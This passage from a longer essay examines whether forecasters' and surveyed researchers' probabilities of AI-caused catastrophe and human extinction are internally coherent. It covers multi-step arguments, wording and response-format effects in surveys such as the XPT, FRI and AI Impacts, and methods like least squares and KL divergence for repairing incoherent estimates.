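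If the forecaster has made a mistake, it is in failing to condition each step's probability on the earlier steps having gone wrong. Suppose the world will handle AI either badly or well, with equal probability, and each of two steps goes wrong 90% of the time in the first case and 10% of the time in the second. Each step then has a 50% chance of going wrong overall, and a careless forecaster would multiply these to get a 25% chance that both do. But if the first step has gone wrong, the world is probably handling AI badly, so the chance that the second goes wrong rises to 82%. The correct chance that both go wrong is therefore 41%. With six such steps, the correct chance that all go wrong is 27%, while the careless method gives 1.6%. It is hard to imagine a world in which five steps have already gone wrong and then estimate the chance that the sixth will too. Carlsmith lists this difficulty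 among his own cautions.

Soares also tried the test on himself. For a three-step version of the argument, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that six steps would give a lower figure, and they did: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% multiply to 69%. Part of the drop comes from his giving a 95% probability that alignment is the harder task in the short version but 90% in the long one. These answers contradict each other, because he was certain of the long version's second premise, so assuming it should not have changed the probability of the next one. He had picked the numbers quickly and rounded them to the nearest 5%, so 5 percentage points was the smallest difference that could have appeared.

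Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, objected that the steps lead readers to picture one AI system, or one group of systems, taking over. Lifland thinks readers should instead consider how humanity could reach a position in which no developer anywhere releases a dangerous system. The distinction matters most when there are many developers. If 20 companies each had an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be 46%, and a reader thinking about a typical company could easily miss that. Lifland's probabilities for the six steps were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. The first and last match Carlsmith's, so the sixfold difference between their totals comes from the middle four steps.

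The opposite worry is that a single question hides how many things must be true for the conclusion to hold. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Refusing to split that up would be a mistake. He thinks arguments divide naturally into a certain number of steps, and that finding them takes judgment. If one underlying factor, such as general incompetence in handling AI, drives several steps, it should become its own step. He also considers three steps close to the minimum for AI: the systems arrive, making them safe is hard, and people fail at it. Someone can doubt each of these separately.

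Carlsmith tries to check how the format affects his estimate by restating the argument. With three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, the product is 4.6%, slightly below the six-premise figure. Strictly speaking, this breaks the first rule, because the shorter version drops the requirement of strong incentives and so covers more cases. Changing the last answer from 20% to 23% would fix it. He also negates the premises, asking for example how likely it is that the systems won't be possible by 2070, and gets a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

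These versions are weaker checks than they look. Carlsmith deliberately made his answers consistent across them, and he admits that he was already used to thinking in six premises. His negated answers are also just the original ones subtracted from 100%. Soares adds that in the negated version any one false premise is enough for survival, so someone who answers 50% to every question would get a 98% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that he meant the negation to address a different bias, the tendency to feel that a low number is more responsible.

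Soares prefers to break survival into steps that must all succeed. In his illustration, which he says doesn't use his own numbers, humanity survives to 2070 only if it gets at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and researchers take it seriously and competently (60%). That comes to 22.5%. Carlsmith rightly objects that people might survive without all three, but his own argument has the same limitation, since catastrophe could happen without all six of his premises. The two lists give a chance of at least 5% for catastrophe and at least 22.5% for survival, leaving nearly three-quarters of the probability covered by neither. Someone could coherently give both sets of answers, but they would hardly narrow down the risk.

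If the product of a person's premise probabilities is 1% but their direct answer is 5%, the test alone doesn't show which figure to keep. The tester could describe a world in which the first few premises have come true and ask about the later ones again. If those answers rise, the product was probably too low. If the person instead lowers their direct answer after noticing a step they had forgotten, the direct answer was probably too high. The product can also be sensitive to the values chosen for the premises. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, which makes a gap between 1% and 5% look fairly minor.

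### Does listing causes raise it?

For causes, where any one is enough, psychologists predict the opposite effect. In the support theory that Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a certain amount of support in the person's mind. The judged probability of A over B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. A description that lists specific cases brings to mind evidence that a general description leaves out, so the cases together have at least as much support as the general description. In one of their studies, people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58% on average, but their figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

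The formula also implies that the probabilities of A and B add up to 1 when one of the two must happen. So the theory predicts that a respondent like Ruth can pass the negation check and still give probabilities for separate causes that add up to more than her total. As in the multiple-stage fallacy, each part gets a moderate probability that doesn't allow enough for the number of parts. The resulting total is too low if the probabilities are multiplied and too high if they are added.

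The closest thing to a large test on AI risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 forecasters estimated the risks from several threats to humanity in 2022. Hadshar and the tournament's organizers report the superforecasters' medians for each cause and for the total risk, which the superforecasters estimated separately. Catastrophe here means more than 10% of people dying within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

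| Outcome | AI | Nuclear | Pathogens | Non-human causes | Sum | Separate total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 1.8% | 0.05% | 8.0% | 9.05% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.012% | 0.0043% | 0.47% | 1% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | – | 0.0014% | 0.04% | 0.3% |

The total is larger than the sum in every row, although support theory predicts the opposite. By 2100, the listed causes add up to less than half of the total extinction risk. There is no 2050 figure for pathogens, but their median even by 2100 was only 0.012%, so they could hardly account for the difference.

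The most likely explanation is again that these are medians, which need not add up when people disagree. The superforecasters' highest estimate for extinction by AI was about 100 billion times their lowest one above zero. The table therefore can't refute support theory, which is about how one person judges. Another possible reason is that the list is incomplete, though it would be strange for superforecasters to put more of the risk on unlisted causes than on AI. The pathogen figures also come from a follow-up survey that most but not all of the participants answered.

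The same problem affects comparisons with experts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. Hadshar reports a 3% chance of extinction by AI, but that figure comes only from the AI specialists, so it shouldn't be treated as part of the 6%.

The individual answers are public and could settle the matter. Analysts have used them to show how far forecasters differ, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares specialists with superforecasters. Nobody seems to have published a check of whether each forecaster's own answers are consistent with each other. Applying the first rule to each forecaster's answers on AI, all causes, extinction and catastrophe would take little work. Adding up the causes would take more care, because of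 the separate pathogen survey.

In a follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters gave a median 1% chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Their median for extinction by AI by 2100 had been 0.225% in the tournament. The follow-up question didn't say that AI had to be the cause. If it is read as asking about extinction by AI, a person who held both median views could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, since a higher chance would push the tournament figure above 0.225%. Read literally, the question covers extinction from all causes, for which the tournament's median was also 1%, as if the arrival of AGI made no difference.

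On Metaculus, the busiest question about human extinction before 2100 has stood at 0.3%, while Hadshar lists a Metaculus forecast of 1.9% under extinction by AI alone. Taken at face value, these figures make extinction by AI about six times as likely as extinction from any cause, which is impossible. But the forecasts may come from different dates, and the AI figure may use a looser definition of extinction. Different users also answer each question, and some have joked that they may as well give extinction a low probability because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

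A similar reversal appeared in the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. Their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was higher when the question specified a failure to control AI than when it covered AI advances of any kind, though not every researcher answered both versions.

### Fifty, a hundred and five hundred years

Periods of time are easier to compare than causes, because the longer period clearly contains the shorter one. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2018 survey that asked 395 Americans for the chance of human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years. Each person answered all three questions, in random order, by typing a percentage. The medians were 1%, 5% and 20%.

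These medians pass the basic test, since a longer period always gets a higher figure, but they imply an odd pattern of risk. If the chance is 1% in the first 50 years and 5% in the first hundred, the risk in the second 50 years is about 4% for people who survive the first. It then falls to about 2% per half-century over the following four centuries. A person could believe this, for example because some technology will be most dangerous when it is new, but it seems likelier that people chose round numbers that felt suitably small, medium and large. For the 50-year question, 34% of participants typed 0 and another 19% typed 1, while only 5% gave anything in between.

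The zeros also make the test too easy, since anyone who answers 0% for 50 years can't give a lower answer for a longer period. The survey's write-up gives medians and averages but not the number of people who gave a lower chance for a longer period, which would measure incoherence directly.

The random order would also make it possible to compare only each person's first answer, given before they had any other period to compare it with, as a reader of the survey suggested. If people who saw the 500-year question first gave much the same figure as those who saw the 50-year question first, the sensible-looking rise from 1% to 20% would come mostly from people adjusting later answers to fit earlier ones.

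## Testing whether wording and response format move the answer

Two questions that describe the same event in different words should get the same answer. This follows from the first rule, because each event contains the other, so neither can be likelier. Rewording a question therefore also tests coherence, even for someone who has only ever thought about one estimate.

### Setting up the test

The two versions of the question need to be logically equivalent. For example, one could ask for the percent chance that no humans will be alive at the end of 2100, and the other could ask people to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance" of the same event. Someone who believes the chance is 2% would answer the second with 50. Replacing "no humans alive" with "civilization destroyed" would change the event, so different answers would not be a sign of incoherence.

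One design gives each person a single version of the question, chosen at random. The groups have to be large because people's estimates of extinction vary so widely that two small groups could differ a lot by chance. If the gap is too big to be chance, the wording caused it. As with the split samples for causes and totals, this design can show an effect on the group but not whether any individual's answers contradict each other.

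The other design gives both versions to the same people. It measures a gap for each person, but someone who remembers answering 2% can convert it to 1 in 50. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, reduced this problem by spreading the questions over several surveys. Their 1,147 respondents answered two sets of forecasting questions in the first survey, three other sets in between, and the original two sets again in the fifth survey with the response formats reversed. A tester using this design for extinction estimates should also have some people answer the same version twice. Otherwise the tester can't tell how much of the gap would have appeared without any rewording.

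The comparison should use the log-odds scale, where a drop in the median from 2% to 1 in 1,000 is a change of 3.0, about the same size as the change from 50% to 95%.

Nobody can enter zero in a 1-in-X format, since every X gives a positive probability. The many people who typed 0 in the 2018 survey of Americans would have to choose a very large X instead. Medians can still be used if fewer than half the answers are zero.

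Averaging percentages can hide a wording effect. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes several online studies that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017, in which the median chance of extinction within 50 years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, a factor of 100,000. Yet the averages all fell between 11% and 18%, so someone comparing only those would have thought the answers were fairly steady. The averages depended mostly on the people who answered 50% or more, who also made up between 11% and 18% of respondents. The studies may have differed in more than wording, so the range of medians doesn't measure a wording effect.

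### Five percent or 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the XPT, also surveyed 912 college graduates about the same risks. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with FRI, describes them as largely from the UK and the US. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

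FRI then went back to the same group with a different format. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. So FRI showed the respondents ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then estimated each risk by filling in the X in "1 in X".

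| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, with examples | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 | 13.6 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 | 13.3 |

In the XPT, experts put the chance of total extinction at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds. The new format moved the public's median more than seven times that far.

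The relation between the two risks hardly changed, though. AI's median was two-fifths of the total in the first format and half of it in the second. Judging by the medians, a tester would have found no incoherence within either set of answers and would have seen the contradiction only by comparing the two sets.

We can't tell from the survey what caused the drop, because FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time. The percentage format may have raised the first answers. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may type 1% or 2% because those are the smallest numbers that come naturally, even though "1 in 50" sounds alarmingly high. The examples may also have lowered the second answers, either by teaching people what small probabilities mean or by suggesting that small numbers were wanted. Everyone answered in percentages first, so they had already thought about the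 question once before giving their second answers. That alone seems very unlikely to explain a 600,000-fold drop, but no group answered the percentage version twice to test it.

Readers disagreed about the cause in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One blamed percentages. Another expected the rare examples to matter more, and suggested testing this by showing one group rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group much more common events as 1-in-X odds, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If only the first group gave tiny estimates, the examples would be responsible, and if only the second did, the format would be. A third group that filled in X without seeing any examples would also be useful.

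FRI has run one follow-up on this. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number still on offer, so the examples clearly affected their answers. Karger is unsure whether these respondents are badly calibrated or only mean that the risk is very low. If they only mean that the risk is very low, their answer is really a ranking, "as unlikely as anything you've shown me", and FRI's choice of list determined which probability they gave.

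None of this shows that the lower figures are right, though Karger does think percentages can mislead. He recalls Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, telling a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI causing human extinction, and then putting the chance at about 15%. But examples can also raise people's answers. In the same interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed her answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. This is one person and one question, but the same method could compare formats across many risks whose frequencies are known. FRI had begun such an experiment by September 2024, with early signs that some formats give more accurate answers than others. Using the most accurate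 format for extinction would still mean assuming that its advantage carries over to a risk with no known frequency.

### Would experts move as far?

An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the XPT announcement, thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected by the response format than the public, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

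The reader who had blamed percentages agreed with this but pointed out that it still allows for massive changes. If the new format lowered superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, both groups would still have moved less than the public. On those invented figures, the experts' 3% for extinction by AI would become about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 1 in 260,000, so the change in format alone would have nearly eliminated the well-known disagreement between the two groups.

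In the 2024 interview, Karger said FRI had not yet tried the new format on superforecasters or experts. Nobody seems to have published such a test since, so we don't know how much the percentage format affected the XPT's headline figures.

Comparing public surveys that used different methods is also risky. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization, reports a median estimate of about 15% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 in its earlier survey of Americans, though the most common answer was about 1%. FRI's college graduates gave 2%. The surveys differed in both their samples and their questions, and either could explain the gap between 15% and 2%, which is 2.2 in log-odds.

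### Three extinction questions for AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys are better suited to isolating the effect of wording, because the researchers randomly assigned different versions of many questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, answered by 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Only 15% of those contacted took part, so their views may not be typical of the field. This doesn't undermine comparisons between versions, because the random assignment was among those who took part.

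Each respondent saw one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the stated cause and in whether there was a time limit.

| Cause named in the question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Average, 2023 | Respondents, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
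| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the outcome in the second row can't be more likely than the one in the first. Yet its median estimate is twice as high. Nobody answered both versions, but if every researcher would have given the broader question an equal or higher estimate, randomly assigned groups should show a reversal only by chance. Chance is a poor explanation because the reversal appeared in both years.

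The medians may exaggerate the size of the difference. If many people answer in round numbers, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The averages are closer together, at 16.2% and 19.4%, but with this many respondents a gap of that size would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

Support theory offers one explanation, since naming a specific danger may bring to mind reasons for worry that "AI advances" doesn't. Alternatively, some researchers may have misread the question. They could have read "What probability do you put on human inability to control future advanced AI systems ..." as asking for the chance of extinction *if* humans can't control these systems, which can be higher than the chance of extinction from AI of any kind without contradiction. Asking respondents how they understood the wording would help separate the two explanations.

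Adding a time limit didn't cause this problem. The median estimate was the same as without a limit and the average was slightly lower, as the first rule requires. Researchers may believe that nearly all the risk falls within the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

Another comparison in the same survey comes closer to showing that individual respondents were inconsistent. Almost everyone also answered a question that assumed AI will eventually outperform humans at every task. They divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The average for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, yet largely the same people gave averages between 14.4% and 19.4% for extinction or disempowerment. Extremely bad outcomes include extinction, and assuming that such powerful AI exists ought to raise the risk. If everyone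 had followed that reasoning, the average for extremely bad outcomes would have been the higher one.

Some of these people may still be coherent. A researcher might expect weaker AI to cause a catastrophe first, or might not regard permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, much as the superforecasters gave only 40% to Carlsmith's sixth premise. The response format is a more likely explanation. People who divide 100% among several outcomes can see that anything they add to one must come from another, while people who answer a single question about extinction don't have that limit. Grace and colleagues call the two sets of answers comparable but note that the direct questions drew somewhat higher estimates. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, while 38% gave that much to extremely bad outcomes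 when dividing up the 100%. The individual answers could show how many people gave the narrower event the higher figure.

Small changes in wording don't always affect people's answers. When respondents were asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, half saw a definition with one extra example, about bias in AI models. Their answers were practically the same as the other half's.

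None of the researchers answered in 1-in-X odds with examples of rare events shown for comparison. Grace and colleagues accept that the effect FRI found might apply to these researchers to some degree, but doubt that it would lower their estimates radically, partly because respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. That pattern is weak reassurance, because worry probably leads people to think about the subject more, and a person can think about a risk for years without asking whether 5% or 0.05% better describes it.

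### Every task and every occupation

One group in the survey estimated when machines working without human help could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group estimated the same for every *occupation*. Both questions were about feasibility, regardless of adoption. An occupation looks like a collection of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In the 2022 survey the dates were 2060 and 2164, and the 2016 survey also found a gap of more than sixty years.

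Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest several:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that no major disruption would hold up science.
- The group asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.
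- "Occupation" may have suggested physical work, which "task" did not.
- Some people may have answered when machines *will* replace workers, despite the instructions.

The first of these would be a sensible reason for different answers, and the last two would mean that people were answering different questions. Only the second is purely an effect of context. A tester could check for it by leaving out the four example jobs for a random subset of respondents, and could check for the first by adding the missing assumption to the question about occupations.

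Comparing dates can magnify a difference in probabilities, as with the 69-year gap here. The forecast for occupations gives a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, so its probability for 2047 must be between 10% and 50%. The forecast for tasks gives a 50% chance by 2047. The gap in log-odds for that year is therefore at most 2.2, far below the 13.6 in FRI's survey of the public.

Response format also changed these dates. Half of the respondents gave the probability of a milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For AI that can do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 years away with the second. Earlier surveys had found a difference in the same direction. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.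 The difference matters for estimates of AI catastrophe by a fixed date, because a person who expects powerful AI in 17 years has more years of danger to consider than one who expects it in 34.

### A vote share reported as a probability

In all these cases, the questions were meant to describe the same event, or one event that was part of another. A dispute in late 2025 involved similar-looking questions about different quantities. FRI repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts called LEAP. One survey question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. FRI originally wrote in its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

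The experts had actually predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best match when asked at the end of 2030, which is different from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% to choose it otherwise. The expected share is 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%. A second expert gives rapid progress a 50% chance but expects the panel to apply a much stricter standard, with 40% choosing it if it happens and 6% otherwise. The expected share is then 0.50 × 40% + 0.50 × 6% = 23%, almost the same as the first expert's, even though the second expert thinks rapid progress is five times as likely.

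A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum spotted the problem, and the blogger titotal analyzed it in detail and discussed it with FRI. FRI had corrected both texts by early December 2025. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

FRI asked respondents to predict the panel's votes so that it could score the predictions in 2030, when people may well disagree about which scenario came true. FRI argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, which rest on several other questions, and titotal accepted that one flawed question out of 18 doesn't discredit the rest. But at least one respondent, a superforecaster, had taken the question as asking for their own probability, and others may have done the same, so even in the corrected report the 23% is probably a mixture of predicted votes and personal probabilities,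 in unknown proportions.

Titotal proposed asking experts for both their own probability of each scenario, which nobody can score objectively, and a separate prediction about the panel, which FRI can score. That would also prevent a false alarm in a coherence test. The first expert above could answer 10% to one question and 22.5% to the other without contradiction, but a tester who treated both answers as probabilities of rapid progress would record a gap of almost 1 in log-odds.

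## Repairing an incoherent set of probabilities

Ruth's questionnaire gives both 4% and 7% as her probability of human extinction by 2100, so an analyst who needs a single figure, perhaps to average with other people's, can't tell which to use. One solution is coherentization, which replaces all of a person's answers with the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, calls the idea behind it minimal mutilation, meaning that the answers should change no more than they have to.

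### Finding the nearest answers

The calculation starts from two constraints. Ruth's answers for the four causes must add up to her answer for the total, and no answer can be below zero. She originally gave 3%, 2%, 1% and 1% for the causes and 4% for the total.

The analyst then chooses a measure of distance. The usual choice, least squares, adds up the squared changes in the answers, so one big change counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Raising Ruth's total by 3 points gives a distance of 3² = 9. Moving each of her five answers by 0.6 points gives 5 × 0.6² = 1.8, the smallest distance to any coherent set. This lowers the causes to 2.4%, 1.4%, 0.4% and 0.4%, and raises the total to 4.6%.

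### Why the score always improves

The new answers also score better than the old ones on squared error, whatever happens. This score is the sum of the squared differences between each answer and its outcome, which is 100 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

| Outcome by 2100 | Ruth's original answers | Repaired answers | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extinction | 31 | 29.2 | 1.8 |
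| Extinction started by AI | 18,631 | 18,629.2 | 1.8 |
| Extinction started by a pandemic | 18,831 | 18,829.2 | 1.8 |
| Extinction started by nuclear war, or by anything else | 19,031 | 19,029.2 | 1.8 |

The reason is easiest to see with only two questions, the chance of extinction and the chance of survival. The two answers give a point on a square. The coherent points form a diagonal line between two corners, one for each outcome, and an incoherent pair of answers lies off the line. The repair takes that pair to the nearest coherent point, moving at a right angle to the line. The original point, the repaired point and either corner therefore form a triangle with its right angle at the repaired point. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the original point to the corner is the squared distance from the repaired point to the corner plus the squared length of the move. The penalty is the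 squared distance to the corner for the outcome that happens, so the repair reduces it by exactly the squared length of the move. Ruth's case has five dimensions and five corners, but the same reasoning gives 1.8.

De Finetti showed that the coherent sets of answers are exactly the weighted averages of the corners, and used squared error to link coherence to this kind of guaranteed improvement. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the result for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Under any continuous proper rule, each incoherent set is beaten in every possible outcome by some coherent set, and no set beats a coherent one in every outcome. Joyce's proof also guarantees that a better set exists, but the projection argument shows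 how to find one, because each scoring rule has a matching distance and the nearest coherent set by that distance always scores better.

### Choosing a distance for small probabilities

Ruth might reasonably object to how much least squares lowered her estimate for nuclear war. It cut that estimate by three-fifths, but cut her estimate for AI by only a fifth. She had thought AI three times as likely as nuclear war to start an extinction, and the repaired estimates make it six times as likely. If she had given nuclear war 0.1%, least squares would have cut it to zero, and no later evidence could have raised it again.

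A proportional distance avoids this. The generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence adds up

p ln(p/q) − p + q

over all the answers, where q is the original answer and p is the repaired one. For Ruth, the nearest set by this measure multiplies every cause by the same factor k and divides the total by k. The causes add up to the total when 7k = 4/k, which makes k = √(4/7), or 0.756.

| Answer | Original | Least squares | Proportional |
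| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 3% | 2.4% | 2.27% |
| Pandemic | 2% | 1.4% | 1.51% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.4% | 0.76% |
| Anything else | 1% | 0.4% | 0.76% |
| Total | 4% | 4.6% | 5.29% |

The two methods give nearly the same probability for an AI catastrophe, but one gives nuclear war almost twice the probability that the other does. The choice of method therefore matters most for the smallest estimates.

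The repaired total can also depend on how finely the questionnaire divides the causes. If it had combined nuclear war and "anything else" into one cause at 2%, least squares would have given a total of 4.75%. If it had split the same 7% among ten causes of similar size, the total would have been 4.27%, because the total would have been only one of eleven answers sharing the adjustment. The proportional total is 5.29% in both cases.

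But the proportional method can give different results for logically equivalent answers. Suppose the questionnaire had asked Ruth for the chance of *no* extinction, and she had answered 96%, which is equivalent to her 4%. Her five answers would then have to add up to 100%, but they would add up to 103%. The proportional repair would divide them all by 1.03, which puts the chance of extinction at 6.8% instead of 5.29%.

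One of the distances that *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* examines is binary KL divergence, which treats an event and its negation alike. Using it to repair Ruth's estimates lowers the probability of each cause by 0.29 on the log-odds scale and raises the total by the same amount. The causes become 2.26%, 1.51%, 0.75% and 0.75%, and the total becomes 5.27%. These are close to the proportional figures but, unlike them, don't depend on whether the question is about catastrophe or survival.

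The repair is guaranteed to improve the score only if the distance used matches the scoring rule. Binary KL matches the logarithmic score, which for each question is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If nuclear war caused extinction, Ruth's original answers would have a logarithmic penalty of 7.88. The binary KL repair would lower it by 0.004, but the least-squares repair would raise it to 8.64, mainly because it had cut her probability for nuclear war to 0.4%. Apart from squared error, the distances in this family can also differ with the direction of measurement, and Pettigrew points out that the guarantee holds only when one measures from the coherent set to the original answers.

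Statistical assumptions about people's errors can also guide the choice. Least squares gives the most likely coherent beliefs if each answer is a coherent belief plus random error, and the errors are typically the same size in percentage points for every question. Equal-sized errors are hard to believe for extinction estimates, because someone whose estimate for superintelligence could easily be off by 10 points is unlikely to be off by 10 points about nuclear war causing extinction. Errors of similar size in log-odds seem more realistic, so I expect binary KL to suit AI risk better than least squares, though nobody seems to have tested this on real answers.

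### Conditional probabilities

Ruth's constraints involve only addition, but conditional probabilities bring in multiplication, which makes the repair harder. Suppose another respondent gives a 50% chance to superintelligence by 2100, 10% to extinction by AI given superintelligence, and 3% to both. By the fourth rule, the first two answers imply that the third should be 5%. The nearest coherent answers by least squares are about 49.9%, 9.2% and 4.6%.

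Repaired answers don't always score better under the usual convention of scoring a conditional estimate only if its condition comes true. For example, if superintelligence arrives and humanity survives, the repair raises the respondent's squared-error penalty from 2,609 to about 2,620.

The proof for simple probabilities fails here because it requires the midpoint of any two coherent sets to be coherent too. Answers of 50%, 10% and 5% are coherent, and so are 10%, 50% and 5%, because the third answer in each set is the product of the first two. Their midpoint is 30%, 30% and 5%, which is incoherent because 30% of 30% is 9%, not 5%.

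Some coherent set of answers is still guaranteed to score better than the originals. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2011), in *Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules*, extended the theorem to conditional probabilities for continuous scoring rules with bounded penalties. In the example, answers of 49.89%, 8.80% and 4.39% do so whether superintelligence never arrives, arrives harmlessly or causes extinction, though they aren't the nearest coherent answers by ordinary distance.

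For such cases, Capotorti and Regoli (2008), in *Coherent correction of inconsistent conditional probability assessments*, look for a coherent set that is close to the original answers but adds as little information as possible beyond what the person gave. Baioletti and Capotorti (2023), in *A further step for efficient corrections of inconsistent probabilistic data sets*, focus on computation, because the memory some older methods need grows exponentially. A tester could avoid the problem by asking only for the chance of superintelligence with extinction and the chance of superintelligence without it, which turns the constraints back into sums. However, many people find it more natural to think about what would happen if superintelligence arrived.

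### Large panels and skipped questions

A spreadsheet can repair Ruth's answers, but large sets of forecasts need better methods because the number of possible outcomes doubles with every new event. Ten separate events can turn out in 1,024 ways, and thirty in more than a billion.

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed the coherent approximation principle, which replaces a panel's answers with the single coherent set of probabilities that has the smallest total squared distance from them. This resolves both disagreements between people and contradictions within each person's answers. Finding that set exactly is impractical for large panels, and their approximate method took hours.

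In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues cut the repair time to about ten seconds for 1,598 forecasts by enforcing coherence in small groups. One group might contain the chance that a share price rises, the chance that the economy grows, and the chance of both. The algorithm repairs each group by least squares. Repairing one group can make another that shares an event with it incoherent again, so the algorithm goes through all the groups repeatedly. No pass can make the squared-error score worse, and in their experiments the answers settled within ten passes.

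The faster method, which repairs small groups of estimates, can leave contradictions that appear only in larger groups. Suppose a person gives three scenarios a 40% chance each and says that no two of them can happen together. Every pair passes because it adds up to only 80%, but all three add up to 120%. In practice, this seems to reduce accuracy very little. On one set of forecasts about stocks, repairing each person's answers with the full set of constraints gave an average penalty of 0.272, compared with 0.273 for the faster method.

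The experiments used five sets of forecasts from students, basketball fans and Houston homeowners. Each person judged 34 events, 24 of them combinations such as "A and B" or "A or not B". The table gives average squared-error penalties with probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1, so answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

| Subject | People | Original answers | Each person repaired | Panel average | Panel repaired together |
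| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's answers separately cut the penalty by 9% to 19%. The theorem guarantees some improvement in squared error, so it is more interesting that the repaired answers also did better on a measure without that guarantee, the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that didn't. This difference rose from 0.129 to 0.210 for the Houston forecasts, and it rose in the other four collections too.

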